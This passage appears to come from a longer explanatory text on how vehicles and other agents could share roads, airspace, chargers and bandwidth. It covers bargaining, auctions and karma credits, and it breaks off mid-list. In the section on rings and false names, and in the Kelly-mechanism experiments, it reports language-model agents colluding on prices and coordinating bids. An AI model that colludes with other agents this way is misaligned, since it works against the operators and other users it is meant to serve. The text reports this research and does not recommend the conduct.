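If vehicles could exchange offers, they could also bargain. In November 2026, *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) tested how language models would do this. One model represented all the automated vehicles on a road and another all the human-driven ones. Both were copies of Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model.

In each round, each model chose a private target for its share of the road's width, then announced a claim with a message. If the two claims added up to no more than the whole road, the models had a deal, and any unclaimed width stayed unused. Otherwise they continued for up to five rounds, and each round of delay reduced the value of a share by a tenth. If they had no deal after the fifth round, a formula divided the road in proportion to the density of each kind of traffic.

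The researchers ran 1,080 trials, varying the densities, the instructions and whether the models received background information about traffic. When both models had instructions to get as much road as possible, they reached a deal in 32 per cent of trials with the background information. At equal densities they did so in only 1 of 15 trials, probably because two aggressive bargainers then have identical claims, like the two cars in the lane, whereas unequal densities suggest who should get more.

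When both models had instructions to be fair, they agreed in 99 per cent of trials, usually in the first round. But in about a quarter of trials, they left more of the road unclaimed than the researchers' threshold allowed. Aggressive models rarely wasted road when they agreed. Counting all trials, including those without agreement, the fair pair reached deals that used nearly the whole road in 98 of 135, compared with 42 of 135 for the aggressive pair.

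Agreement also depended on which side's model was fair. The models agreed in 84 per cent of trials when the automated vehicles' model was fair and the human drivers' model was aggressive, but in only 55 per cent when the roles were reversed. Without the background information, the second figure rose to 70 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the information made agreement harder by giving the human drivers' model reasons to insist on more space, such as slow reactions and larger safety gaps.

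Under the study's scoring, however, the models had little to gain by bargaining. The fallback formula uses the whole road, so applying it at the start would have produced the highest possible total value. After five failed rounds, the same division was worth only 66 per cent as much. Bargaining could still be worthwhile if it revealed something the formula ignores, such as an urgent trip, but this experiment included no such trips.

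The study is also far from real traffic, with no moving vehicles, lanes, collisions or travel times. Zhou and colleagues present the models as a way to simulate how two populations might divide a road, not as a proposal for cars to negotiate in sentences, and they note that they used a single model with three trials per condition. Two robotaxis that meet head-on in a one-car lane have to decide which one reverses, and giving one of them 60 per cent of the lane would not solve that problem.

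### Drones file plans, satellite operators send messages

Rival operators in the air and in orbit already have to coordinate. Drone companies mostly do so before take-off by checking their flight plans against one another and changing any that overlap, a process called *strategic deconfliction*. ASTM F3548, an industry standard from 2021, sets out how their computers exchange the plans.

Each operator uses a service supplier, which describes a planned flight as blocks of airspace with start and end times. A shared directory records which suppliers have flights in which area. Before filing a new flight, a supplier looks up which other suppliers have flights nearby, gets the details directly from them and checks for overlaps. It then files the flight with proof that it has the latest version of every nearby plan. If another supplier has changed a plan in the meantime, the directory rejects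 the filing, and the first supplier has to check again. Two companies therefore cannot book the same block by filing at the same moment.

Every flight has a priority level. A supplier may plan a high-priority flight through the airspace of a lower-priority one, whose operator receives a notice and has to adapt. The reverse is not allowed. Under the standard, regulators decide which flights deserve which level and whether flights of equal priority may overlap. If overlap is not allowed, the flight already on file keeps its airspace.

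The European Union's first-come, first-served rule for drones applies only among flights of equal priority. Special operations, such as medical, police and firefighting flights, go first. A company can file early or ask for more airspace and time than it needs, as it can when booking a charging bay.

In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to share airspace near Dallas by exchanging flight plans. In August 2025, it proposed rules that rely on strategic deconfliction for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Its older rule for small drones, Part 107, requires each one to yield to all aircraft. Read literally, the rule requires two drones that meet to yield to each other, which is the same problem as with the cars in the lane.

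Satellite operators have no equivalent rulebook. The US military tracks objects in orbit and warns operators of close approaches and when to expect them. Each operator decides what risk to accept, and many move a satellite if the chance of a collision exceeds about 1 in 10,000. No binding international rule determines which of two working satellites must move. If only one can manoeuvre, it does; otherwise the operators have to agree.

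Operators do not always manage to coordinate. In September 2019, the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite out of the way of one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. When the two organisations were in contact a few days earlier, the collision risk was low and SpaceX saw no need to act. The estimated risk then rose above 1 in 1,000, but SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing the later messages.

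Waiting is dangerous here, unlike on a street, because the satellites keep moving while their operators decide. It can also be dangerous for both satellites to manoeuvre, if each operator assumes the other satellite will stay on course. This matters more as satellites begin to manoeuvre automatically. NASA and SpaceX agreed in 2021 that Starlink satellites would move out of the way and NASA's spacecraft would stay on course. The rule works because the same side always moves, so both operators know what to do even if a message is missed.

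Where there is no such agreement, the operator that accepts less risk tends to move out of the way. SpaceX has told US regulators that its satellites manoeuvre when the risk of collision reaches about 3 in 10 million, far below the usual threshold. A cautious operator therefore spends fuel avoiding satellites whose owners would have accepted the risk, just as a cautious robotaxi loses time by yielding to a bolder one. Drone operators avoid this problem because the filed plans determine who has to change course, regardless of how much risk each company accepts.

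### From a shortage of road to a shortage of charge

Right-of-way rules set the order in which vehicles use a road, but they don't add road space. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to see fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Afterwards, streets in the north of the city were gridlocked. Waymo said many of its cars drove away once the traffic cleared, while others ran out of charge as they idled and had to be towed.

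The number of Waymo cars affected on July 4 is uncertain. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports dozens of stalled cars, several of them out of battery. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) puts the number affected at around a dozen and lists unexpected road closures among the causes. Waymo declined to give KQED a figure.

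An electric car uses little energy standing still, but a robotaxi also has to power its sensors and computers. Suppose it draws 3 kilowatts in total. In a two-hour jam, every car that starts with less than 6 kilowatt-hours runs out of power. If the dead cars block lanes and stretch the jam to four hours, the threshold rises to 12 kilowatt-hours, so more cars run out and block more lanes. This loop resembles congestion collapse on the early Internet, where senders responded to delayed packets by adding more packets to the queue.

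The jam also delayed the crews who could have cleared it, because tow trucks need the same streets. Trock reports that Waymo's staff and the local authorities took several hours to get in and clear the cars. Buses got stuck as well. In a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), the mayor wrote that immobilised robotaxis had blocked key streets and trapped the city's shuttles.

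It is hard to tell how much of the jam the robotaxis caused. A city transport official told KQED that the system could not handle so many people, and a bus passenger said human drivers made the delays worse by breaking traffic laws. A car that goes dead after two hours in a jam also cannot have caused those two hours. But according to the mayor's letter, Waymo's cars were already struggling with the crowds before the fireworks began.

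Alvarez (2026) reports in *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie calls for tougher robotaxi rules* that the mayor asked California's regulators, among other standards, to require companies to show they can quickly remove disabled cars from traffic lanes and to share live data with the city. Removal is difficult once the streets are full, so a company could act earlier by limiting how many cars it sends into a crowded area and recalling each one while it still has enough charge to wait out a long jam and reach a charger. Both measures cost the company fares on one of the busiest nights of the year, while much of the benefit goes to people on buses and in other cars.

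## Should agents buy priority in an auction?

A robotaxi company would have more reason to keep cars out of a crowded district if each car had to pay for the delay it caused. An auction can set that price without the city estimating it, and software can bid at every junction, which would be too much trouble for a human driver.

In the simplest auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose the three delivery vans bid for the single charging bay, which is worth €30 to the grocery company, €60 to the pharmacy and €90 to the parcel company. The parcel van could win by bidding just over €60, but it has to guess what the pharmacy van will offer. If it guesses €40 and bids too little, the bay goes to the pharmacy, which gains €30 less from it than the parcel company would.

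In a *second-price auction*, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the vans submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the bay is worth to them, the parcel van wins and pays €60. Bidding €70 would not save it money, because the price would still be €60, and bidding €50 would lose it the bay. The pharmacy van could win by bidding €100, but it would then pay €90 for something worth €60 to it. A van's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it wins, so bidding the true value is best whatever the others do.

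### Paying for the delay of others

The €60 is also what the pharmacy company loses because the parcel van is there. *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) payments extend this idea to allocations with many winners. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total reported benefit, and each agent pays the total amount the others lose because it is there.

Suppose three cars reach a junction together and each takes two seconds to cross. The auctioneer lets the car with the highest cost of delay go first.

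| Car | Cost of delay per second | Waits | Cost of its own wait | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 cents | 0 seconds | 0 cents | 8 cents |
| B | 3 cents | 2 seconds | 6 cents | 2 cents |
| C | 1 cent | 4 seconds | 4 cents | 0 cents |

A delays B and C by two seconds each, which costs B 6 cents and C 2 cents, so A pays 8 cents. B delays only C, by two seconds, so it pays 2 cents. C pays nothing because it delays no other car. The waiting costs 10 cents in total, compared with 26 cents if the cars crossed in the opposite order.

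No car gains by lying about its losses. If B claimed to lose 6 cents per second, it would go first and save 6 cents of waiting, but it would pay 12 cents instead of 2. If A claimed to lose only 2 cents per second, it would pay 6 cents less but wait two seconds, which would cost it 10 cents.

All this assumes that no more cars arrive. Suppose car D, which loses 4 cents for each second it waits, pulls up while A is crossing. D goes ahead of B, and B's wait doubles to four seconds. If B had claimed 4.5 cents per second at the start, it would have stayed ahead of D and saved 6 cents. Its payment would still have been 2 cents, because the auctioneer calculated it before D arrived.

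*Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (Rey, Levin and Dixit, 2020) reports this problem in simulations of a million cars at a four-lane junction. With ordinary VCG payments, some drivers could lower their total cost by exaggerating their cost of delay. The remedy is to also charge each car for the delay it is expected to cause later arrivals. In the example, B would then pay for delaying cars like D, and D's delay costs 8 cents, which is more than B would save.

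To calculate these payments, the auctioneer must know how often cars arrive and what they tend to bid. A simple method took about a hundredth of a second per car at a four-lane junction, but drivers could still gain by lying when some lanes were busier than others. A version that tracks each lane fixed this, but needed more than ten seconds per car with six lanes and more than a thousand seconds with eight. The payments are also much smaller than in the example. Rey and colleagues assumed that drivers value their time at $5 to $10 an hour. In one test, those who valued it most paid an average of 0.35 to 0.65 cents per crossing, depending on their lane, so the cost of handling payments could easily exceed the benefit.

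### Auctions at simulated junctions

*A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (Vasirani and Ossowski, 2014) adds bids to the reservation system that Dresner and Stone designed for junctions. Each car submits a bid with its request, and the junction manager looks for the set of non-conflicting requests with the highest total bid. Winners pay what they bid. High bidders typically had about 30 per cent less delay than low bidders. Bidding more than about ten times the average brought little further benefit, because even the highest bidders have to wait for the cars in front.

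In light traffic, the average delay under the auction was about the same as under first come, first served. In heavy traffic it was noticeably higher, because one large bid can beat several small bids from cars that could all have crossed at once. If a car that bids €5 needs the same squares of the junction as three cars that bid €1 each, the auction admits the one car and stops the other three.

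Vasirani and Ossowski responded by using prices to spread traffic over more junctions. Each junction sets a minimum price and adjusts it in proportion to excess demand, so if 20 per cent more cars want to cross than the junction can best handle, the price rises by 20 per cent. In a simulation of Madrid's main roads, average trips were shorter than under first come, first served. But the auction had an advantage in this comparison. As Santos, Fernández and colleagues (2024) explain in *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies*, drivers in the first-come, first-served runs chose routes as if the roads were empty, while those in the auction runs saw prices that rose with congestion. Giving drivers a free congestion map might have achieved some of the same gain.

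The effects of bids are also hard to separate from those of other causes in *Auction-based autonomous intersection management*, in which Carlino, Boyles and Stone simulated 30,000 trips in each of four American cities. A program called a *wallet* bid for each driver by dividing the driver's remaining budget by the number of junctions left. In a second version, all drivers bid the same amount and the side with the most bids won, which favoured longer queues. In a third, the city's software multiplied some bids to help drivers who had waited a long time or to keep traffic moving.

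| City | First come, first served | Equal bids | Auction | Auction with city's multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 81 min | 80 min | 77 min | 72 min |
| Baton Rouge | 27 min | 29 min | 30 min | 21 min |
| Seattle | 79 min | 49 min | 44 min | 58 min |
| San Francisco | 31 min | 31 min | 27 min | 26 min |

In Seattle, the auction cut the average trip time by 34 minutes, but equal bids alone cut it by 30, so most of the gain came from letting long queues go first. In San Francisco, equal bids made no difference to the average, but the auction did. In Baton Rouge, the auction made the average trip longer. *Intersection auctions and reservation-based control in dynamic traffic assignment* (2015) similarly reports that much of the benefit of auctions over first come, first served came from giving longer queues a larger share of the junction.

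A limit on the number of cars can also matter more than the bids. *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles* (Roocroft and Rinaldi, 2025) studied an auction in which groups of drivers bid for the next green light, while a cap limited how many cars could enter a congested district from one road. With a cap of 250 cars an hour, an average of 365 got in, compared with 608 under a fixed-time method that shortened the green light. Delays were generally lower as well. But the auction kept closer to the cap because it counted cars and excluded that road once the quota was full, which a system without bidding could also do.

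### Bidding for a share

An auction for bandwidth or electric power can divide the capacity among several agents. In the *Kelly mechanism*, each agent offers money, receives a share of the capacity C in proportion to its offer, and pays the whole offer. This is the rule for weighted shares with money in place of weights. The price per unit is the sum of the offers divided by C. If every agent treats this price as fixed, each buys until another unit is worth no more to it than the price, and the capacity goes where it is worth most.

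A large agent, however, can see that its own offer raises the price of everything it buys. Suppose there are 10 units of capacity, which one large agent values at €2 each and many small agents value at €1 each. The best division gives all 10 to the large agent, for a benefit of €20. But once the large agent holds half the capacity at a price of €1, offering another euro gets it only half a unit more, because the offer also raises the price of all its units. That half unit is worth €1 to it, so it has no reason to offer more. The total benefit is then 5 × €2 + 5 × €1 = €15, a quarter less than the best possible.

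*Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proved that strategic bidding never reduces the total benefit from using the resource by more than a quarter. The bound also holds across a network of links. It leaves out payments because they only move money from one party to another.

The proof assumes that each extra unit is worth no more to an agent than the one before. This is reasonable for a file transfer, which finishes sooner with more bandwidth. The guarantee does not apply to a ventilator alarm that needs 2 units to work and gets nothing from 1, because the second unit is worth more than the first. The bound also assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent bids for itself.

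Language-model agents may not bid that way. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid under the Kelly mechanism for ten rounds. In a game with two agents, each valued the whole resource at 2. At the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the resource and gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half but gains 0.9.

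Over successive games, the agents' bids fell together towards the outcome with the highest joint gain. But Yao and colleagues had told the agents in the prompt that lower bids would benefit everyone, advised them to signal cooperation by bidding low, and suggested punishing a rival who took advantage. When they told agents to consider only the current round, the bids moved to the Nash equilibrium. The experiment therefore shows that the model can carry out such a strategy, but is weak evidence that it would choose one unprompted.

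In groups of more than two, agents that saw one another's bids still cooperated, but those that saw only the total behaved erratically and did not reach the joint optimum. An agent needs only the total to work out its payoff, but it cannot tell from the total who raised a bid.

Lower bids reduce the operator's income without necessarily changing who gets what. Other users are harmed once agents with different needs match one another's bids, because the shares then stop reflecting those needs. In a related game about production quantities, Yao and colleagues found that agents acted alike when their valuations differed slightly but abruptly went back to pursuing their own interest when the gap was large. If the same is true of bids, agents would mostly match bids when their needs are similar and matching does little harm.

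### Rings and false names

Agents bidding for priority could collude on price, even if they see it as cooperation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. These agents were sellers, but buyers at an auction have the same incentive to coordinate, in their case to keep prices down.

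Second-price auctions are especially vulnerable to collusion. Suppose the pharmacy and parcel companies agree that the pharmacy van will not bid. The parcel van then pays €30 instead of €60, and its company can give half of the saving to the pharmacy company. The winner's own bid doesn't set the price, which makes honest bidding safe but also lets the parcel van keep bidding €90. The pharmacy van would have to outbid that, so it has no reason to break the agreement. If winners paid their own bids, the parcel van would have to bid just over €30 to get the same saving, and the pharmacy van could then take the bay for slightly more.

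An operator can limit a ring's savings by setting a minimum price. With a minimum of €50, the ring would save only €10, but the bay would stay empty on nights when no van valued it at €50 or more. The operator can also keep bids and names secret, which fits what Yao and colleagues found about agents that saw only totals. But bidders who cannot see the other bids cannot tell whether the operator has invented one. A false bid of €89 would raise the parcel van's price by €29. An outside auditor with access to the records could check for false bids, but the audit would cost money. Making winners pay their own bids weakens rings, but bidders must then go back to guessing what others will bid.

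Banning agreements between bidders doesn't help when one company owns several of the bidders, because the company can choose to enter only the van with the highest value.

A company can also pretend to be several. Suppose a site auctions two neighbouring bays with VCG payments. A truck needs both and values the pair at €10. A fleet with two vans also wants both, and values them at €8. If both bid honestly, the truck wins and pays €8. But suppose the fleet registers its vans as two unrelated companies, and each bids €10 for one bay. The vans win with a combined bid of €20, and neither pays anything. If either van were absent, the other bidders' reported benefit would be at most €10, the same as with it present, so its harm under the VCG formula, and therefore its payment, is zero.

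In a 2004 paper, Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved that when bidders want combinations of items, no auction can both make such *false-name bids* useless and always choose the best allocation. Selling the two bays only as a pair stops the trick, but wastes a bay whenever the winner needs just one. Verifying identities, for instance through vehicle registrations, is another defence, but it takes administration, reveals who travels where, and doesn't stop two real companies from agreeing to bid €10 each.

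An advantage of the Kelly mechanism is that an agent can't increase its share by splitting its offer. Two offers of €2 get the same total share as one offer of €4, whereas under equal shares per connection, an agent would get more by opening a second connection.

### Trading bots and the price of trying

For years, bots that trade on *blockchains* have bid real money for priority. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that a network of computers extends one block at a time. Each block has limited room, and the first trade to reach a mispriced asset takes the profit.

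On Ethereum, a large blockchain, users attach fees to their transactions, and the operators who assembled the blocks generally put the highest fees first. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), by Philip Daian and colleagues, describes the resulting *priority gas auctions* ("gas" is Ethereum's unit of computing work). Bots watched one another's pending transactions and kept replacing their own with versions that offered higher fees. The losing transaction often still entered the block, where it failed, cost its owner a fee and took up space that other users were competing for.

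Two changes in 2021 dealt with part of the problem. The research company Flashbots introduced a private channel through which bots could send sealed bids to the operators, so losing bids no longer had to take up room in a block. Ethereum adopted a base fee on every transaction, to which users who want priority add a tip. The base fee rises by up to an eighth from one block to the next when blocks are fuller than a target and falls when they are emptier, much like Vasirani and Ossowski's minimum prices at junctions. The network destroys the base fee, so an operator cannot profit from filling blocks with its own transactions to drive the fee up.

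Cheaper and faster blockchains then developed a different problem. A bot that cannot see the opportunities or its rivals' bids in time can send a stream of transactions that each look for a profitable trade and stop if there is none. Suppose an attempt costs a tenth of a cent and a successful one earns €1. Attempts are then profitable as long as more than one in a thousand succeeds, so competing bots may together make up to a thousand attempts for each opportunity.

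Flashbots reported in *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) that such spam used more than half the computing capacity of leading networks built on top of Ethereum with a common software kit, while the bots paid less than a tenth of the fees. On Solana, another fast blockchain, trading bots took up about 40 per cent of block space. Adding capacity does not solve this, because it makes attempts cheaper, so bots make more of them.

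An auction for a charging bay or a junction could fail in the same way if bids and bookings are free. The operator could charge a small deposit for each one and refund it when the vehicle turns up. But a deposit high enough to deter a fleet may burden a private driver.

### Auctions with invented money

Bidders need not spend real money if they all work for one operator. Prediger, Moreira and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Autonomous Resource Orchestration for 5G Edge Slicing*, divided the processors and bandwidth of a small mobile-network installation among three services, each with its own bidding agent. An operator describes the situation in ordinary language, for example by reporting a fire. A language model then assigns each affected service a priority from 1 to 10, which determines its budget, its income and how aggressively it bids.

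The language model then does nothing more until the next instruction. Every 30 seconds, ordinary software collects the bids, which also depend on how overloaded each service is. The highest bidder gets the extra capacity it asked for and pays the second-highest bid from its budget. The software takes the capacity from unused reserves first and then from the other services, but never pushes a service below a guaranteed minimum. This keeps a slow and somewhat unpredictable model out of decisions that have to be quick and regular. But if the model misreads an instruction, the wrong priorities stay in force until someone sends another.

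In the main test, which Prediger and colleagues repeated 30 times, police, firefighters and an ambulance service shared 35 megabits per second for 15 minutes. Each service streamed video as a measure of quality. The firefighters got priority 9 after three minutes, the police got 9 after seven, and the ambulance service got 10, the highest priority, after ten. Yet the ambulance service had the lowest average video bitrate over the whole run, at 5.8 megabits per second, compared with 6.0 for the police and 9.7 for the firefighters.

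That average partly reflects timing, since the ambulance had high priority for only the last third of the test and had to compete with the police for some of that. But the auction also had two weaknesses. When the police got priority, the ambulance, which had the lowest priority, lost 51 per cent of its bandwidth, while the firefighters lost almost nothing. Bandwidth began to shift within one auction, but video quality took another one to two minutes to follow, which is a long time in an emergency. An operator who knows that the ambulance needs a certain bandwidth could reserve it without an auction.

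A formula produces the bids, so none of these agents can lie to gain an advantage, and the second-price rule serves little purpose. Prediger and colleagues did not compare the auction with simply dividing bandwidth by priority, so it is unclear what the bidding adds.

### Need and wealth

The main objection to auctions with real money is that a bid reflects what the bidder can afford as well as what it needs. Suppose two passengers would each give up an hour's pay to arrive ten minutes sooner. One earns €15 an hour and the other €150. Measured in hours of their own work, the time matters equally to both, but the second bids ten times as much and will win almost every time. VCG payments give both a reason to bid truthfully, but they don't correct for the difference in what each can afford.

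Vasirani and Ossowski raise the question in a footnote and reply that rich drivers would contribute much more to the upkeep of public roads. That benefits poorer people if the money goes to roads or buses they use, but it does not help a passenger with little money who needs to reach a hospital tonight.

A more direct reply is to return the money. In *Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020), cars that go first pay the cars that wait, so someone who often yields would at least be paid for it. But paying the losers gives them a reason to lie about how much they lose by waiting. In the three-car example, the payments total 10 cents, so an equal rebate would give each car 3.3 cents. If C claimed to lose 2.9 cents per second instead of 1, it would still go last and pay nothing, but A and B would pay 17.6 cents between them, and C's rebate would rise to 5.9 cents. Rey and colleagues note that the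 scheme in *Pay for Intersection Priority* held up in tests against dishonest drivers but has not been proven to make honesty the best strategy. A city could avoid most of the problem by pooling the money from all junctions and dividing it equally among residents, because a single bid would then hardly affect anyone's rebate.

Equal budgets go further, since they remove the link between bids and income. Carlino and colleagues suggest giving every driver the same number of credits each week or month, to spend on one fast trip or spread over many. They would issue credits per driver, not per car, because rich people could otherwise get more by buying more cars. A bid then shows how much a trip matters compared with the same driver's other trips. It still cannot show whether one person's most important trip matters more than another's, and the advantage disappears if drivers can sell their credits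 for money. (Credits that drivers earn by giving way are a separate design.)

The city can also adjust the bids. In Carlino and colleagues' simulations, it multiplied the bids of drivers who had waited a long time. Outside Austin, this and the other multipliers helped low bidders so much that their trips took about as long as high bidders' trips. That answers the objection about wealth, but it also removes most of the advantage high bidders were paying for. Without such help, low bidders can wait a very long time. In Rey and colleagues' simulations, which had no fairness rule, the lowest bidders' waits rose steeply once cars arrived faster than the junction could serve them.

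Santos and colleagues examined what Spanish law would require of junctions that work like Vasirani and Ossowski's. Roads are public property in Spain, and people have a right to move freely on them. They conclude that, unless there is a free alternative route, a driver who does not pay must still be able to cross after a wait whose length is announced in advance. The public authority would have to set a maximum price, and emergency vehicles would cross first without paying. Discounts could depend on income, the number of passengers or the lack of public transport nearby. The operator would keep records of bids and crossings for about five years so that auditors could check them.

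These protections also have drawbacks. When several drivers bid the maximum price, the auction cannot rank them, so the junction needs another rule, such as order of arrival. Discounts by income require the operator to know people's incomes. Exempt classes work only if the junction can verify who belongs to them, and they become less useful as they grow, just as "urgent" labels in a processor queue become less useful as more jobs carry them.

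Auctions could let a robotaxi firm with rich investors drive out a smaller competitor by outbidding it for chargers every night, even at a loss. A limit on how many auctions one owner may win would prevent that, but it would sometimes give a charger to a vehicle that needs it less.

Companies bid only for themselves, even when they are equally wealthy. The pharmacy van's €60 bid includes nothing for the patients waiting for their medicine. The city could apply a multiplier here too. If it counted the pharmacy's bids at 1.6 times their value, the pharmacy van would beat the parcel van by €96 to €90. Under the rule Carlino and colleagues use, it would pay €90 divided by 1.6, or €56.25, which is less than it bid. But the multiplier can't come from the auction, so someone has to decide how much the patients' wait should count.

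## Can priority be earned by giving way?

Cars that meet at narrow places every day could decide who goes first without using money if giving way today earned them an advantage later. *Karma* is a system built on this idea, using credits that agents cannot buy or sell. When two agents meet, each submits a sealed bid of no more than its balance. The higher bidder goes first and gives the credits it bid either to the agent that waits or to everyone. The total number of credits stays the same, so the scheme can run indefinitely.

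In 2003, a file-sharing network used the name "karma" for credits that users earned by uploading and spent by downloading, at a fixed rate. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to self-driving cars at junctions and let each car decide how much going first was worth.

### Four meetings in a narrow lane

Cars A and B meet four times in a lane with room for one. Waiting costs a car 10 cents if its passenger is in a hurry and 1 cent otherwise. Each car starts with 5 credits. A car whose passenger is in a hurry bids 3 credits, or all its credits if it has fewer than 3. Any other car bids 1. The winner pays the loser.

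| Meeting | In a hurry | Bids (A, B) | Goes first | Credits afterwards (A, B) | Delay cost with karma | With turns, A first | With a coin toss, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3, 1 | A | 2, 8 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | B | 1, 3 | B | 5, 5 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | B | 1, 3 | B | 8, 2 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 4 | Both | 3, 2 | A | 5, 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | | | 13 cents | 22 cents | 26.5 cents |

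Under karma, each car goes first twice, as it would under strict turn-taking, but it can use those turns when it needs them. Turn-taking ignores urgency, so its total depends on which car happens to go first. The total is 22 cents if A does and 31 cents if B does, which averages to 26.5 cents, the same as for a coin toss.

Karma works only while the cars have credits. If B alone had been in a hurry at the fourth meeting, it would have won by bidding its last 2 credits. A could then have gone first at a fifth meeting by bidding 1, however urgent B's trip was.

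### Paying the loser or paying everyone

If the winner pays the loser, the two cars can settle between themselves. Sharing the payments among all agents requires a central record, but it makes agents less likely to run out of credits. If 100 cars meet in 50 pairs and every winner pays 3 credits into a shared pool, each car gets 1.5 back. Each winner is then down 1.5 credits and each loser is up 1.5, instead of the 3 they would lose or gain if winners paid losers directly.

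In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) compared paying the loser with sharing out the payments, using simulations of 200 agents. Sharing gave lower delay costs and more equal results at every level of foresight they tried. The difference was large for short-sighted agents and small for far-sighted ones, which kept a reserve under either rule. When agents ignored the future completely and paid the loser, they bid everything they had every time. Eventually one agent at a time held all the credits, and coin tosses settled the contests among the rest.

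### Why an agent would save its credits

Only the agent itself knows how urgent its task is, so if it could get priority by claiming to be in a hurry, it would always do so. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-day example to explain how repetition helps. A fast lane has room for half the drivers each day. Each driver has one token for the two days and a 50% chance of being in a hurry on any given day.

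Suppose the lane saves a driver 10 cents on an urgent trip and 1 cent on an ordinary one. A driver with an ordinary trip on the first day can gain 1 cent by using the token or keep it for the second day. Keeping it is worth least if everyone else does the same, because only half the tokens then get their owners into the lane on the second day. Even then, a kept token is worth 2.75 cents on average, half the lane's average saving of 5.5 cents. So drivers do best to use the token on the first day if their trip is urgent and keep it otherwise. This holds whatever the others do, as long as the lane saves more than three times as much on an urgent trip as on an ordinary one.

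Under karma, an agent also chooses how much to bid. It picks the bid b that minimises

u × P(wait | b) + α × E[V(k′)],

where u is the cost of waiting now, P(wait | b) is the chance of losing with that bid, k′ is the balance afterwards, and V(k′) is the cost the agent expects from then on with that balance. The factor α, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the future. An agent with α near 0 spends everything as soon as it is in a hurry, while one with a higher α saves.

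The value of a credit depends on what other agents bid, which depends on what credits are worth to them. In their 2022 paper, Elokda and colleagues proved that in a very large population with random meetings, there is always a Nash equilibrium in which the distribution of credit balances stays constant. They did not prove that there is only one, or that agents would find it. The equilibrium they computed looks sensible. For instance, an agent that is low on credits and expects to need the airport road tomorrow bids nothing today.

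### Delay costs and equal turns

A planner that could see everyone's urgency and always served the more urgent agent would minimise total delay weighted by urgency, but some agents would wait far more often than others. Strict turn-taking equalises the turns but ignores urgency. In the 2022 simulations, agents were occasionally in a hurry, and their delays then counted ten times as much as usual. Far-sighted agents using karma came close to the planner's weighted total, and shared both turns and weighted delay much more equally than under the planner.

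The earlier simulations by Censi and colleagues had a similar result with 200 cars that were in a hurry half the time and lost nothing by waiting otherwise. With α at 0.85, karma almost matched the planner on both measures. From α = 0.4 upwards, cars also lost less by waiting under karma than under a simple rule of bidding 1 credit when in a hurry and nothing otherwise, because at equilibrium they adjust their bids to their balances.

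But more foresight is not always better. In the 2022 paper, agents that valued the future as much as the present bid a single credit when in a hurry and nothing otherwise. Many then had no credits when they needed them, and the turns became very unequal.

Karma compares an agent's trip today only with that agent's other trips. Elokda and colleagues (2025) show that, under certain conditions, the equilibrium maximises the product of all agents' long-run gains from having priority. This is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of those gains, which is the proportional fairness rule for bandwidth with long-run gains in place of rates.

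If the three delivery vans competed for their charger with karma and had the same needs every night, each would get the bay about one night in three. The pharmacy van would no longer starve, but the companies would earn an average of €240 a night, compared with €270 under the auction. Karma doesn't account for a charge always being worth three times as much to the parcel company as to the grocery company.

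The credit system also gives no extra turns to an agent that is in a hurry more often. In one of the 2022 simulations, most agents were in a hurry 10 per cent of the time, but one in ten was in a hurry half the time. Those agents won 44 per cent of their contests, whereas a planner with full information would have let them win 68 per cent. Withholding extra turns is reasonable for a commuter who always leaves home late, but not for an ambulance. An operator can give ambulances a larger share of the redistributed credits, but someone has to decide how much larger, as with the multipliers in auctions.

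### Learning what a credit is worth

Computing the equilibrium requires knowing how the whole population behaves, which no car does. Berriaud, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *To Spend or to Gain*, propose a rule that needs only the agent's own record. In their model, winners pay the highest losing bid and everyone shares the payments equally. The agent keeps an estimate, μ, of what a credit is worth, and updates it after every auction:

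bid = value of winning / μ

new μ = old μ + ε × (credits paid − credits received)

Here ε is a small step size. If winning is worth 0.6 and μ is 0.1, the agent bids 6 credits. If it wins, pays 5 and gets 2 back, μ rises to 0.13 when ε is 0.01. The agent would then bid only 4.6 credits for the same benefit next time. An agent therefore bids less after spending more than it receives, and more after accumulating credits.

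Berriaud and colleagues proved three results:

- If rivals' bids come from a fixed distribution, the agent's average cost approaches the best it could have achieved with hindsight, apart from a small gap. The gap exists because a losing bid can set the price, so a loser could have earned more credits by bidding just below the winner. It should shrink as the number of agents grows.
- If all agents follow the rule with the same step size, their estimates settle down, provided that each agent's balance responds to changes in the estimates in a sufficiently regular way.
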